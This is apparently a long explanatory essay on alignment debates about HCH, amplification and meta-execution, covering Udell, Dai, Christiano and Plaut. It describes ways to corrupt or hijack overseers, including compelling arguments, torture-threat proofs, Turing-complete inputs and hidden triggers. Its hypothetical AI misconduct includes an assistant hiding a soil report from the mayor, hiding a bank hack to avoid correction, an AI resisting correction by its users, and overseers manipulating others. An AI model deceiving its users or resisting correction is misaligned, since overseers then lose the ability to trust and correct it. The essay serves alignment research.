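The experiment doesn't show that the people who changed their minds made a mistake, because reasonable people disagree about these policies. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, while an assistant in amplification is supposed to help. And the people in both studies judged alone, whereas amplification would give H other assistants to check the claims. This could help a lot if those assistants are honest, but very little if they have the same slant.

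### Questions that could turn an honest researcher

David Udell, then a PhD student in philosophy, applied the worry to HCH itself in 2022. He argued that the questions HCH would search through probably include "adversarial questions", which would change a researcher's goals so much that the researcher stopped answering in good faith. Any copy that met one would then have reason to mislead the copies above it in the tree, and nobody outside could be sure that an answer still came from someone who shared their aims.

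Political ideologies show that words can make people abandon their old goals, but Udell didn't think ideology was an intractable problem for HCH. Developers can choose a level-headed person, warn them about ideological arguments, and copy only that person's thinking during serious research.

Udell was more worried about threats. Suppose a researcher in the tree runs a powerful theorem prover, and it returns a valid proof that someone will simulate many copies of the researcher and torture those copies forever unless the researcher gives a certain answer. Being careful might not help, because a careful person who checked the proof and found no error would have more reason to comply. Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, but that is only evidence about the questions people have already explored. Udell also thought that a computer search over all short texts might find some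 that change a person's goals without containing any argument.

He concluded that the problem was tractable. The person H could follow a rulebook that forbids open-ended searches and requires H to refuse questions about politics or decision theory, the study of rational choice. Developers could limit the length of messages in the tree, and have some copies review the work of others and remove any that seem corrupted. Dangerous questions are a by-product of the search, so he hoped that deliberate efforts to suppress them would keep up as the tree grew.

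Reviewing everyone's work roughly doubles the resources needed, and these measures leave the system unable to help with whole subjects. Dai asked whether this meant giving up on AI's help with moral and social progress, which can hardly avoid politics. Udell thought so, at least for the first such system, because he believed that people reason hopelessly badly about politics and that a later system could deal with it. Dai also pointed out that a rival's AI could search for a message that looks innocent but triggers a dangerous question deep inside the tree, even if the tree never ran such a search itself. Udell replied that he had been picturing a world without AI-assisted adversaries who could reach the system, an assumption that is hard to meet in 2026.

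Another reader thought the danger could arise without an adversary. A strange text that brainwashes one person into passing it on will probably die out, because a small copying error breaks it. The patterns that survive in a large group are the ones people repair when they go slightly wrong, and these would look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature. Udell agreed. This point makes the rulebook look weaker, since a rule can forbid a strange search much more easily than groupthink.

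### When every answer has the same slant

H can also depart from the task without any change of goals. One of Udell's critics imagined asking H for the capital of France when H knows that the world will be saved if the output is "42" and doomed otherwise. A well-meaning H answers "42", and so does a perfect copy of H. More realistically, H might be asked which transit design is cheaper, believe that the city has a more urgent problem, and slant the answer to draw attention to it. Armstrong described a similar case, in which an overseer distrusts the people at higher levels and decides, for good reasons, to manipulate them.

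In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum, a questioner raised a related worry with Christiano (2021). Developers want their training data to convey some instruction, but they get whatever people produce when they try to convey it. The model can learn something about those people from the pattern in how their data departs from the instruction. If they all depart from it in the same direction, more data won't average out the bias and may only make it easier to learn.

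Christiano mostly didn't think this was a major issue. He described H as an organised process rather than an isolated person, with contractors and researchers who discuss hard cases and notice when a model keeps producing outputs that put pressure on the people judging them. The developers would collect answers to the kinds of questions that matter, so H wouldn't have to extrapolate. H also wouldn't make many value judgements or need to be especially wise, because H's job is to help build a process that responds sensibly to evidence. He granted that people make systematic errors, which can be worse than random ones, but thought a system could make such errors and still be far from turning against its users. He was more concerned about outputs so heavily optimised that they make H behave malignly.

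This answer deals well with one odd or careless overseer, but it is less convincing about weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, because colleagues can only flag a bad answer if it looks bad to them. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, 71% to 90% of individual evaluators got worse after RLHF, depending on the task, so a committee of them might not have done much better.

The questioner also remained uneasy because every free-text reply involves some judgement about what is worth saying. And if a contractor gives plain answers only to avoid being removed from the project, a model that learns from those answers might learn to hide its aims, as the contractor does.

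### Choosing better judges

The researcher who had questioned Dai's comparison with machine learning hoped to solve human safety problems by training the people who supervise each AI. An AI could learn from these people to consider whether humanity is ready for a technology before providing it. Such training would surely help with known weaknesses, such as a tendency to approve confident arguments. But it can only cover questions that somebody has already thought of, which excludes the new questions that would arise by round twenty.

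Dai asked how anyone could train a person to resist deliberate manipulation by an AI. He argued that the attacker has the easier job because it can check whether the target now believes what it wanted, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. The researcher thought good habits of reasoning would help somewhat. Dai also worried that a small group of supervisors who decided what every AI may do would have enormous power, which might corrupt them. The researcher agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

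Dai's own proposal was that an AI should ultimately aim at whatever idealised human judges would conclude after long reflection. Each judge would be a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain, living with others in a safe and familiar virtual world where no outsider could manipulate them. Running the simulation would take far too much computing power, so for now the AI would treat real people's answers as evidence of what the idealised judges would say. If the real people later became corrupted, a more powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealised answer for itself.

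One objection is that sheltered people make poor judges of things they have never experienced. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind after some people offered to waterboard him. Dai and Christiano both answered that idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement. Unlike real people, they would meet strange things only when they were ready. This is a good answer, and the researcher who had raised the objection withdrew it.

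The proposal has other problems. The simulated people keep all of a real person's weaknesses, and only their surroundings protect them. They might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and act differently as a result, or favour themselves over the real people they stand for. The proposal may also be hard to reconcile with corrigibility. Dai wanted the AI to start protecting itself from real people immediately and resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal, because they might become corrupted in ways it can't yet detect. The AI would resist correction just as firmly if it were wrong about what the idealised people would say.

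### The person who trains the system and the person it serves

Christiano thinks the discussion mixes up two roles. Some people train the system to reason helpfully, and he accepts that developers have to deal with those people's weaknesses, partly by training them and partly by not relying on them to be perfect. Other people use the finished system to get what they want. Developers can't replace the users with trained experts, because the system's purpose is to serve the users.

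Dai pointed out that Christiano's essay on corrigibility described a single person as both overseer and user. Christiano explained that he usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains a system to answer questions such as "What should the agent do to be corrigible to Alice?", where Alice is the user, and the agent acts on the answers. Dai replied that this must be a limited sort of corrigibility, since Google won't let Alice modify the agent or switch it off, and suggested calling it "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies".

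The separation makes the task more manageable, because developers can select, train and monitor a few overseers but not the public. It doesn't protect Alice, though, who might ask her perfectly helpful assistant for the strongest argument on some moral question and get one that is wrong but irresistible. Christiano agrees that manipulating people's values is much easier than helping them deliberate well. He suggests building AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, and setting defaults that make their values less likely to be corrupted. He describes his disagreement with Dai about how important and tractable the various problems are as mild.

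According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the agenda aims to create assistants that help people specify human values and make philosophical progress, roughly as a large, competent team would, only faster and more cheaply. The assistants aren't meant to be able to solve the problem of specifying values or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress.

Dai worries that AI may help more with some tasks than with others. He imagines a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an AI that is faithful to its user, brilliant at designing such weapons, and only slightly better than people at everything else. Nobody wants the weapons to exist, but once several nations have the AI, they will probably get the weapons much sooner than they would have without it.

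## The view that hard questions can be reduced to familiar ones

Christiano's main reply to both worries is that a group can split a strange question until each member sees only something ordinary. Both worries assume that a person or a model has to answer the question as it arrives. If splitting works, H never faces the kind of question that H would judge badly, and the learned copy mostly gets questions that developers could have sampled in advance.

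Christiano considers random failures easier to guard against than attacks. Any agent may fail at random, and he imagines that on one day in a million he might want to see the world destroyed. A group can guard against this by giving the same work to several copies of an agent, since two are unlikely to fail at once. An attack, meaning any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, works on every copy. If a clever argument convinces one Christiano to sabotage the project, it will also convince every other copy that reads it.

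Security amplification means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any member, and repeating this in every round of amplification and distillation. In October 2016 Christiano proposed measuring security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. Each round has to multiply that difficulty, because adding a fixed amount would take too many rounds. The agents also have to be fairly secure at the start, and the method only removes weaknesses that come from people. If training creates a new weakness, such as a tendency to approve any proposal containing a certain rare word, developers need another remedy.

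### Handling a question without reading it

Christiano calls his proposed method meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, a piece of text that can include labels standing for other messages or for agents. A member who receives "Does [red] cost more than [blue]?" sees those words and two labels, and each label could stand for a single number or a thousand-page report. The member can open a label, start a new agent, send someone a question and read the reply, or finish by sending back an answer.

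The assessment of a transit proposal might go like this:

1. The first member receives the question "What should be done?", with labels for the system's memory and the new proposal.
2. Without opening the proposal, this member asks another one, "Which claims in [proposal] concern cost?"
3. That member gets a list of sections, again as labels, and passes each section to someone else.
4. Only the members at the bottom open a label and find actual words from the proposal, and each of them sees very few.
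5. The answers travel back up as labels too, so the first member can compare two costs without reading how anybody worked them out.

The system can build even its final output from the answers to tiny questions. To write a reply, it asks what the reply's first character is, then what number represents that character, then whether that number is odd or even.

Nobody can alter a message once it exists, though anyone can write a new one. Members therefore never have to guess who else relies on a message or why. They only have to give accurate and helpful answers. Each step uses part of a fixed budget, perhaps a billion operations, and a member who asks a question has to pass on some of that budget with it.

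In ordinary HCH the person at the top reads the question, but here that person reads only a general request in which a label stands in for the question. A reader, Donovan, guessed that this extra step provides most of the security and that the rest of the scheme provides the capability. Nobody answered him, but the guess fits Christiano's explanation. A few members read pieces of the original text. What the others see depends partly on the input, which an attacker may control, and partly on how their colleagues chose to process it. Those colleagues try to avoid writing anything that would trigger a bad response in another member, and the attacker has to overcome their efforts.

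Developers can also choose how much a member may read at once, from a textbook chapter down to the few words of low-bandwidth oversight. Inputs must be very short if developers want to test every possible one. A vocabulary of a thousand words already allows a billion three-word messages, so nobody could test every possible forty-word passage. But the text can be split in stages. One round can divide a long document into sentences and the next can divide the sentences into words, with more care at each stage because the tasks are smaller.

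### Three attacks

Christiano tried the idea out on three imaginary weaknesses. In the first, an agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the words "not playing solitaire". The agent doesn't know this, so it can't watch out for them. In meta-execution, one copy of the agent would see only "the sentence with list of words [x]", and another would work out that the sentence denies that somebody is doing something, with labels for the person and the activity. A separate copy would look at each word and answer questions about it. Together the copies can understand the sentence, although none of them ever puts the phrase together.

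A member might still use the phrase by accident when writing to a colleague. Christiano suggests that members choose their wording partly at random, so that an attacker can't steer them towards particular unusual words. The phrase may still come up by chance in a long computation, but duplicate copies can correct these failures. If the phrase is as common as "one more", he thinks the agent was too fragile to begin with.

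An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to handle, because the danger is in its meaning, which somebody eventually has to judge. Christiano counts an argument as unreasonably compelling if someone who fully understood how they came to accept it would think they shouldn't have. He hopes the group could judge the argument's structure by asking questions like "Does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" If a single step is misleading, the group can split it further. If the steps are misleading as a whole, members can review a summary of how the group evaluated the argument, then a summary of that review, and so on.

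But an argument might remain convincing at every level, and then the system could never be harder to attack than that argument is to find, no matter how many rounds were added. Christiano struggled to think of a plausible example, and suspected that anything which passed so many reviews would be convincing for reasons that people endorse. Udell's researcher, who finds a valid proof that a threat of torture is real, may be a counterexample. Every step of the proof is correct, and a careful reviewer might well endorse giving in. The researcher would still have stopped cooperating, so it isn't enough that people endorse the reasons.

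The last weakness is a broken intuition. A person may react immediately to a question that takes twenty seconds to read, with no idea where the reaction comes from. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes someone panic and answer irrationally. The group can ask copies about many random variations of the question, look for reasons to distrust intuition on this subject, and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence. If the intuition passes these tests, he doesn't think it is clear why it should count as a weakness.

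These checks should work well against reactions that depend on wording or on one odd detail. They would be much less help to Dai's player, who is wondering whether to delete a duplicate creature. Every variation could produce the same untrained response, so passing the checks would show that the intuition is stable but not that it is right.

Christiano admits that these arguments are vague, but others can test his claims by having people play the members. They could pick a simple idea and see whether a group makes good decisions without any member encountering it, even while an opponent tries to slip it in. He had spent part of a summer on a programming project built around meta-execution, which made him significantly more optimistic about such claims, though he was unsure whether the approach was a practical way to automate programming.

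### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

A later version of the argument is an attempt to make "simple" precise. It assumes that every question has a complexity k, and that the group can keep splitting questions into simpler ones until it reaches foundational questions, which are too simple to split and have complexity k₀. The simplest attack on an individual has complexity kᴬ. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k₀, which would make all the foundational questions safe.

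Suppose also that every split reduces complexity by at least d. If someone asks the group a question with complexity below kᴬ + d, its members only see pieces below kᴬ, which are safe. The simplest attack on the group therefore has complexity at least kᴬ + d. A group made of such groups raises this minimum to kᴬ + 2d, and enough rounds should make attacks too complex for anyone to find.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random letters, think of an event in his life, or work down from broad subjects to narrow ones. He could use any strategy that isn't actively evil. About half the time, he picks a question in one of these ways and then chooses a random subquestion that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the chance that he ends up with the question Q, its complexity is:

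k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

The score is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. A question that he would pick once in 1,024 tries scores 10 bits, and each extra bit halves the chance. The score measures unfamiliarity more than difficulty. "What is the meaning of life?" is hard but scores low, while a string of twelve random letters scores high.

A subquestion can be simpler than the question it came from because many other questions lead to it too. "When did [a] happen?" comes up when someone asks whether [a] caused the Great Depression, and also when someone asks whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose the parent questions are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each has N subquestions. Half the time Christiano goes through a parent, he reaches the parent Qᵢ with probability µ(Qᵢ), and he then has one chance in N of choosing the subquestion Q′. Adding this up over all the parents gives:

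µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

If N is 16, the sum is divided by 32, a penalty of 5 bits. The subquestion needs enough parents to offset this. The table assumes parents of 40 bits, each of which Christiano would pick about once in a trillion tries.

| Number of parents | Greatest possible complexity of the subquestion | Guaranteed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 bits | None |
| 32 | 40 bits | None |
| 1,000 | About 35 bits | About 5 bits |
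| 1,000,000 | About 25 bits | About 15 bits |

With 32 parent questions, the gain from having many parents only offsets the loss. More generally, a split guarantees a reduction only if someone who saw the subquestion would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from. The real reduction may be larger than the table shows, since Christiano might also think of the subquestion directly.

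"What will construction cost?" passes this test, because it comes up for almost any building project. If a member is shown forty words from a proposal and has to judge whether the writer is hiding a fault, that question probably fails, since forty words are usually enough to identify the document. It would be better to split off the question of whether [claim] leaves out a cost that [other claim] includes, which could come from thousands of proposals. But somebody first has to extract the claims from the forty words without reading all those words together.

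If every split did remove 5 bits, each round would make attacks 32 times harder to find. Starting from a person who fails on one random question in 10⁸, fifteen rounds would produce a group that fails on fewer than one in 10³⁰.

Christiano didn't think his definition could be the right one. He expected a better version to require that even a small set of subquestions connects to a much larger set of parents. This matters because an attacker chooses the question, and if nearly all subquestions have thousands of parents but a few have only one, the attacker will target those few.

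### What testing can establish

The argument still depends on the foundational questions being safe, which Christiano thinks developers can check. A person who made up a question every thirty seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce about 2 million. He suspects that if they deliberately looked for attacks, they would find them ten to a thousand times as often as by choosing questions at random. Their year's work would then be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions.

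He would be surprised if this turned up an attack against a thoughtful overseer who had been warned about the known dangers. He feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ random questions not to contain one and "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. The whole argument depends on the complexity of the simplest attack, and these figures leave a very wide range for it, from about 27 to 100 bits.

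Suppose testers try 10⁸ truly random questions and see no failures. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10⁸, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. At that rate, the ten-level tree of 11 billion questions would still contain about 330 failures.

The result also applies only to questions like those in the test. Christiano measures how far another source of questions is from µ by the question whose probability increases most under the new source. If the source is 20 bits away, some questions may be about a million times more likely than in the test, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10⁸ to about 3%. Twenty bits isn't much, since picking the most persuasive of a million random proposals applies about that much selection.

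The true rate could still be zero, since 3% is only the test's upper bound. But developers who rely on the test have to keep the questions that individuals see within a few bits of the ones they tested. Splitting is supposed to achieve this, which is why the two parts of Christiano's argument depend on each other.

Much of the 10⁸ also comes from his guess about how much better than chance the testers would be. Two million random questions without a failure only limit the failure rate to 1.5 in a million. A shift of 20 bits would multiply that limit by about a million, which puts it above 100%, so the test would no longer limit the failure rate.

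Dai doubted that testing could find the right weaknesses. Testers can discover only the kinds of failure they are able to find, and an AI with different abilities may discover others. Somebody also has to recognise a failure when it happens, and an overseer who has just been tricked may be unable to. Christiano said he would be satisfied with protection against attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai didn't see how this made the problem easier, because a slightly smarter attacker can find weaknesses the testers missed.

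Splitting a question partly answers Dai, since it is supposed to remove weaknesses that nobody has discovered. The group doesn't need to know which phrase is magic. If it did, the system's security would depend on the testers being at least as clever as the attackers.

### A small core of reasoning

If the splitting goes far enough, each member needs to know very little. Christiano describes an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common questions. Developers could put those responses in a giant table, and the system would do all its thinking by repeatedly looking up responses. If this were enough to produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning, the questions in the table would form a universal core.

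If people can reason about everything in this way, then some core exists, because the core could include every question a person can express in a lifetime. Nobody knows whether a small core exists. The alternative is that a group of impoverished overseers gets stuck at some level, no matter how large the group is.

A very large organisation could check at most roughly a billion questions one by one. This would take 5,000 people a year, with each person checking 200,000 questions. Random testing would be a poor substitute, because a random sample of 100 million questions would have at most about a one in ten chance of including the rarest question in the table.

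Christiano expects the core to capture how people work out answers to questions such as which theory of rational choice is correct, not to include the answers themselves. If amplification works well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and a 50% chance that it would use a messy one learned from people. An explicit core would make the system much easier to verify. He thought the theoretical research then under way at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was most likely to add value by finding one.

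Relying on a small core also changes the reason for trusting the system. One researcher asked readers to imagine Bob, whom a company hires online to answer subquestions using his common sense. His good intentions are supposed to make the whole system safe. In a second version, safety experts replace Bob with a table of 100 million questions, each with its subquestions and simple code for combining the answers. In a third, Bob follows a manual the experts wrote. With either the table or the manual, the system's safety depends on how well the experts prepared, and Bob's good intentions hardly matter.

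The researcher thought that these versions gave better grounds for confidence than Bob's common sense. A commenter objected that they lose an attraction of Christiano's approach, which was that researchers wouldn't need to notice and solve every critical problem of reasoning before building the system. The researcher partly agreed. Still, people can see past a typo that a table couldn't handle, and the experts could add a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong. That helps with small slips, but someone who sees only three words at a time has little chance to notice anything larger.

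### Skills that don't come apart

People can't use some of what they know when a task is split into small pieces. Dai's example is translation. A fluent translator has learned from an enormous number of sentences, but she can use most of that knowledge only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If the system divides the sentence among people who each see one word, they can't use that kind of knowledge.

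Christiano proposes to keep splitting anyway. Translation quality would fall, and eventually the system might know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. He hopes it could then learn French from outside sources, including human experts, and store what it learned. The system would still have to weigh the benefits of those sources against the risks, but that problem might be separate from training the agent safely.

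He also sketched how a group might translate a sentence without a translator. It would divide the sentence in two at every possible point, ask for the likely meanings of each part, and then ask which combinations of meanings were plausible. Dai pointed out that a model can learn translation from pairs of sentences, but this method would require it to learn linguistics instead, which may be harder.

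Dai found a similar difficulty in chemistry. A model might learn to predict some property of a molecule from measurements, but the obvious way to split the task would require it to simulate quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that the subtasks can't be much harder to learn than the task itself. He thought the system would sometimes have to use a pattern that works for no visible reason, and that developers would then need a separate argument that using it was safe.

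Losing the ability to translate French would be acceptable for the sake of safety. Dai's more serious worry is that people's ability to cooperate may be like their ability to translate. When he tries to be helpful, he forms a picture of the other person from everything he knows, uses it to work out what they mean, and balances their request against their values and their need to stay in control. He can't explain how he does most of this. An overseer who saw only small pieces would take requests too literally, often without realising that they were ambiguous.

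Learning these skills from people outside the system doesn't solve the problem. If the system shows them large pieces of text, it may corrupt them and then learn from corrupted people, but if it shows them only small pieces, it won't get all the knowledge it needs. Dai concluded there was no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

Christiano thought this objection was reasonable but not decisive, because he expects less of a corrigible assistant than Dai had assumed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to make money, and it hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence. It would be a failure of corrigibility if the assistant hid the hack to avoid correction. The core therefore doesn't have to understand people well at first, as long as it avoids turning against them and gets better at understanding them as it grows.

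That makes a suitable core easier to find, but the assistant may be in use long before it finishes growing. Dai argued that until the assistant can understand its users about as well as another person, it will either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano granted that it might be more dangerous than a human assistant but didn't think it had to be. He also wasn't convinced that it would be worse at understanding people once its general abilities reached a human level.

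The lost skills also make it harder to persuade developers to use the method. A company that splits questions less will have a more capable product, so its rivals will feel pressure to split less too. Cotra's summary had offered hope that the method could be both safe and as capable as the best systems. Dai thought it could be safe if it divided tasks finely enough, or could match the best systems if it didn't, but apparently couldn't do both.

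Christiano replied that he was trying to match particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning and the kind of search that AlphaZero used. Copying human expertise raised different problems, and he didn't think all of them had clean solutions. Those problems were easier to set aside in 2018 than they are now, because developers now usually begin by training a model to predict vast amounts of human writing. A system that couldn't safely learn from whole sentences would lose much of what makes current models useful.

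### Safe members and an unsafe group

The group may do something dangerous even if no member sees anything dangerous. An entrant for Christiano's 2018 prize argued this from the fact that meta-execution is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. One label can hold a long list of symbols and another can mark a position in the list, while members follow simple rules for changing them. So an attacker might be able to send an input that works as a program, which the group would run.

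Suppose a contractor's proposal includes an annex with ten thousand small rules for calculating costs. Each member of the group applies one rule, such as replacing one symbol with another, and finds nothing odd about it. Together, the rules produce a glowing recommendation that the contractor wrote. No member is fooled, because none of them judges the recommendation.

The entrant acknowledged that a particular group might be unable to run arbitrary programs even though the general method can. But useful systems tend to acquire this ability by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a collection of examples from computing, argues that it is hard to write a useful system without it. Hackers who can't add their own code to a program exploit something similar when they chain together fragments of its existing code. A limit on the number of operations doesn't help much, since a harmful program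 can be short.

When a system can compute anything, the danger arises from letting the input determine which computation it runs, not from the ability alone. A clerk with a pencil and plenty of paper can also carry out any computation, but doesn't follow every instruction that arrives by mail. A clerk who reads a whole letter is more likely to notice that the input is determining the computation than one who sees three words of it. The entrant credited another researcher, William Saunders, with the related point that showing each member less makes that member safer but may make the group worse at detecting malicious inputs.

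A group can also turn uncooperative without an attacker, if the patterns of behaviour that spread best through it come to pursue their own goals. Christiano thought he could probably solve this by applying the same methods to groups as to individuals, though he found the subject confusing and said it lacked tools for analysis.

He was more worried that reasonable questions could add up to a harmful plan. Suppose a member asks, "What does the user want?" and learns that the mayor wants the tram line open by spring. The member then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The best way to meet the deadline may be to hide a report about soft ground, because the mayor would stop the work if she read it. The group would then be deceiving the person it serves, even though each member honestly answered an innocent question.

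Christiano would have the member ask what the system should do, given that this is its best guess about what the mayor wants. Because that guess may be wrong, the system has a reason to check with her. The group should also recognise that something is wrong if its plan involves stopping her from interfering. The difference between the two questions is easy to miss. Dai and another reader misunderstood the example when Christiano first gave it. Dai had assumed that any sensible answer to the original question would already allow for uncertainty about the user's values. If specialists who were looking for the problem missed it, H might miss it too during ordinary work.

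This may be why Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. He gave no reason in the note, but in his later account of security amplification he wrote that the scheme can't work if H merely tries to be sensible. H has to understand which kinds of optimisation make a group uncooperative and avoid starting them. Christiano thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he was hopeful mainly because he expected theoretical progress. Translation may also be part of the reason, since a group that only splits questions loses skills it can't rebuild on its own.

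A reader of the 2016 proposal later asked why people so rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution any more. The reader had found only one passing reference to either in three years of posts on the forum LessWrong. The only person to reply said the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

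## The view that training can keep up with new questions

Splitting questions can keep strange ones away from H and the learned copy. Christiano also relies on a second approach, in which developers let the questions become strange and keep training the model on them. A sceptic objected that a powerful system would keep producing odd inputs unlike anything in its training. Christiano agreed that nobody should expect good performance on such inputs if training had stopped, but he plans to train on the odd inputs the system produces.

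In round twenty, the transit assistant might misjudge the first few financing schemes it sees. H and a group of assistants would then work through some of them slowly, and the model would train on the results. Nobody would have needed to foresee these schemes back in round three, but the city has to be able to withstand any mistakes in the first few assessments.

### Each version trains the next

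In Christiano's scheme, people gradually drop out of the training. Each system chooses its successor's practice questions, and many copies of that system deliberate together to answer them. The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If the system at time T behaves well, it produces good training for the system at T+1, which therefore behaves well and trains the next.

For this step to work, the copies together have to reach good answers to questions that none of them could answer alone. Their practice questions have to cover what the successor will meet, and most of Dai's four requirements are about this. The successor also has to be able to learn those answers, and it mustn't do anything irreversible while it is still learning.

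When Dai raised the problem of tasks that nobody can foresee, Christiano answered that he would collect the problems the system actually faces and train on those. This removes the need to predict the next round's questions, but the system meets each new kind of question before it has trained on any examples of it. How well this works depends largely on how bad the system's early mistakes can be.

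### How much harm fits between updates

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes the case where early mistakes are tolerable. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over long periods. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results. Over T decisions, Christiano wants the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to stay within:

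O(ρk√T)

The O means "up to a constant factor". He derives the result by valuing each decision as if the system would be perfectly aligned from then on. The loss over the whole run then equals the sum of the losses from individual decisions, which training can reduce one at a time.

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss falls. If the constant is 1 and k is 100, the limit on the average loss after 10,000 decisions is ρ, which gives no protection because no single decision can lose more than ρ anyway. The limit falls to ρ/10 after a million decisions and ρ/100 after 100 million. This is reassuring for a system that checks millions of invoices, but not for a city that signs a single thirty-year contract.

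Researchers have proved limits of this kind only for "convex" problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expected something similar to hold. He argued that if training can't find the best possible model, unaligned systems are handicapped as well as aligned ones, and the experiments he knew of fitted the theory.

The derivation also assumes a perfect score for every decision. In practice the scores come from people, who may not learn for years whether a tram line was a good idea. Retraining therefore moves the model towards what H approves of, including H's mistakes.

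Small decisions can also add up to serious harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin that world through a thousand small steps if people couldn't understand the purpose of each one. He considers this part of the problem of finding a good training objective, and sets aside sudden catastrophes as a separate problem.

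### Failures that can't wait for retraining

If one mistake could disable the training process, developers have to find it beforehand. Christiano's argument about the Pope's edict is supposed to show that this is possible, since a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs must be able to recognise them. Testers can try to use that ability to find those inputs.

In adversarial training, an attacking system searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. Developers train the model to behave well on those inputs, and the attacker searches again. If the model approves any proposal that contains a certain rare word, the attacker has a decent chance of finding the word. If the trigger is instead a digitally signed edict, the attacker has no realistic chance of producing it, because a digital signature is easy to check but practically impossible to forge. The trigger could also be the factors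 of some enormous number, which anyone can check by multiplying but nobody knows how to find.

For triggers like these, Christiano proposes inspecting the model's internals. If testers found the part that checks the signature, they could force its result to "valid" and see what the rest of the model does, without having an edict. The idea is clever, but somebody has to understand the model well enough to recognise the check. It also can't help with cases like the AI whose electricity use keeps growing, where there may be no trigger to find.

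Christiano wants the amplified system to do the attacking, and would devote about half its training to checking whether the current model is safe. Dai objected that a checker that does well on average might find the faults in every possible model except the one it has to check. Christiano replied that the checker would get the same task about the current model over and over, so failing on that model would ruin its average.

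Dai then asked why it would be enough for *most* versions to pass. With more than 100 versions, a 99% success rate could still include a dangerous one. Christiano proposed freezing a version that seems fine and testing it for much longer before using it. That helps with the version people end up using, but a dangerous version that existed for a while during training might already have influenced its successors.

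He also hopes the standard isn't very hard to meet, because leaving a wide margin around irreversible actions may not be much harder to learn than the task itself. One critic thought that in large tasks, avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from doing the task. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of all its reasoning. Dividing the work into small decisions doesn't help much, because a flaw in the AI's picture of the world would make many of them wrong in the same way. The critic seems right about nuclear war, but for a transit plan, a wide margin might just mean that the assistant recommends waiting before the city signs anything.

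### Asking for help

Plaut argues that more training can't settle every new case, because the old data may be compatible with several answers. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on a counter with nothing else on it. If it later finds a vase in the way, its training data wouldn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but then the robot would have the same problem with something else.

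He wants the system to recognise such situations, ask a person, and do something harmless until the person replies. One supervisor could then look after many systems, since most of the time none of them would need help.

Plaut and his collaborators tried this in CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then allowed the agent to hand over control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Using several elaborate detectors of unfamiliar inputs to decide when to ask for help worked no better than asking at random.

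One of the two best methods was to ask for help with a fixed probability at every step. An agent that has missed the coin plays longer, so it has more chances to ask. This works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall meant signing the contract, the help would come too late.

Language models do somewhat better with a plain instruction to quit. Plaut and his collaborators gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks and told them to quit whenever they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of mentioning safety. And in a tree, when a member quits, the member above gets no answer and someone still has to deal with the question.

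Plaut and his collaborators proved that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases, even if some mistakes are permanent. For the result to hold, the agent has to know exactly how similar each situation is to those it has already seen, and what it learned in one situation has to carry over to similar ones. Plaut calls such a perfect measure of similarity unrealistic.

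Even if the share of questions that need a person's help shrinks as the number of questions grows, the number of requests can still be huge. If requests grew with the square root of the number of questions, the tree of 11 billion questions would produce about 105,000 requests. At thirty seconds each, one person could answer them in about six months. If requests grew with the 0.9th power, there would be about 1.1 billion, or 5,500 years of work for one person. Both growth rates satisfy the theorem's condition. Thirty seconds is also optimistic, because these questions reach a person only when they are strange.

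The mentor also has to know the answer. In CoinRun the mentor knows that the goal is the coin, but H may be no better than the model at judging whether to delete a duplicate creature. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking. He intends the method to be part of training, in which developers make the agent uncertain about its real objective so that it has a reason to ask.

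### Choosing a rule that people find plausible

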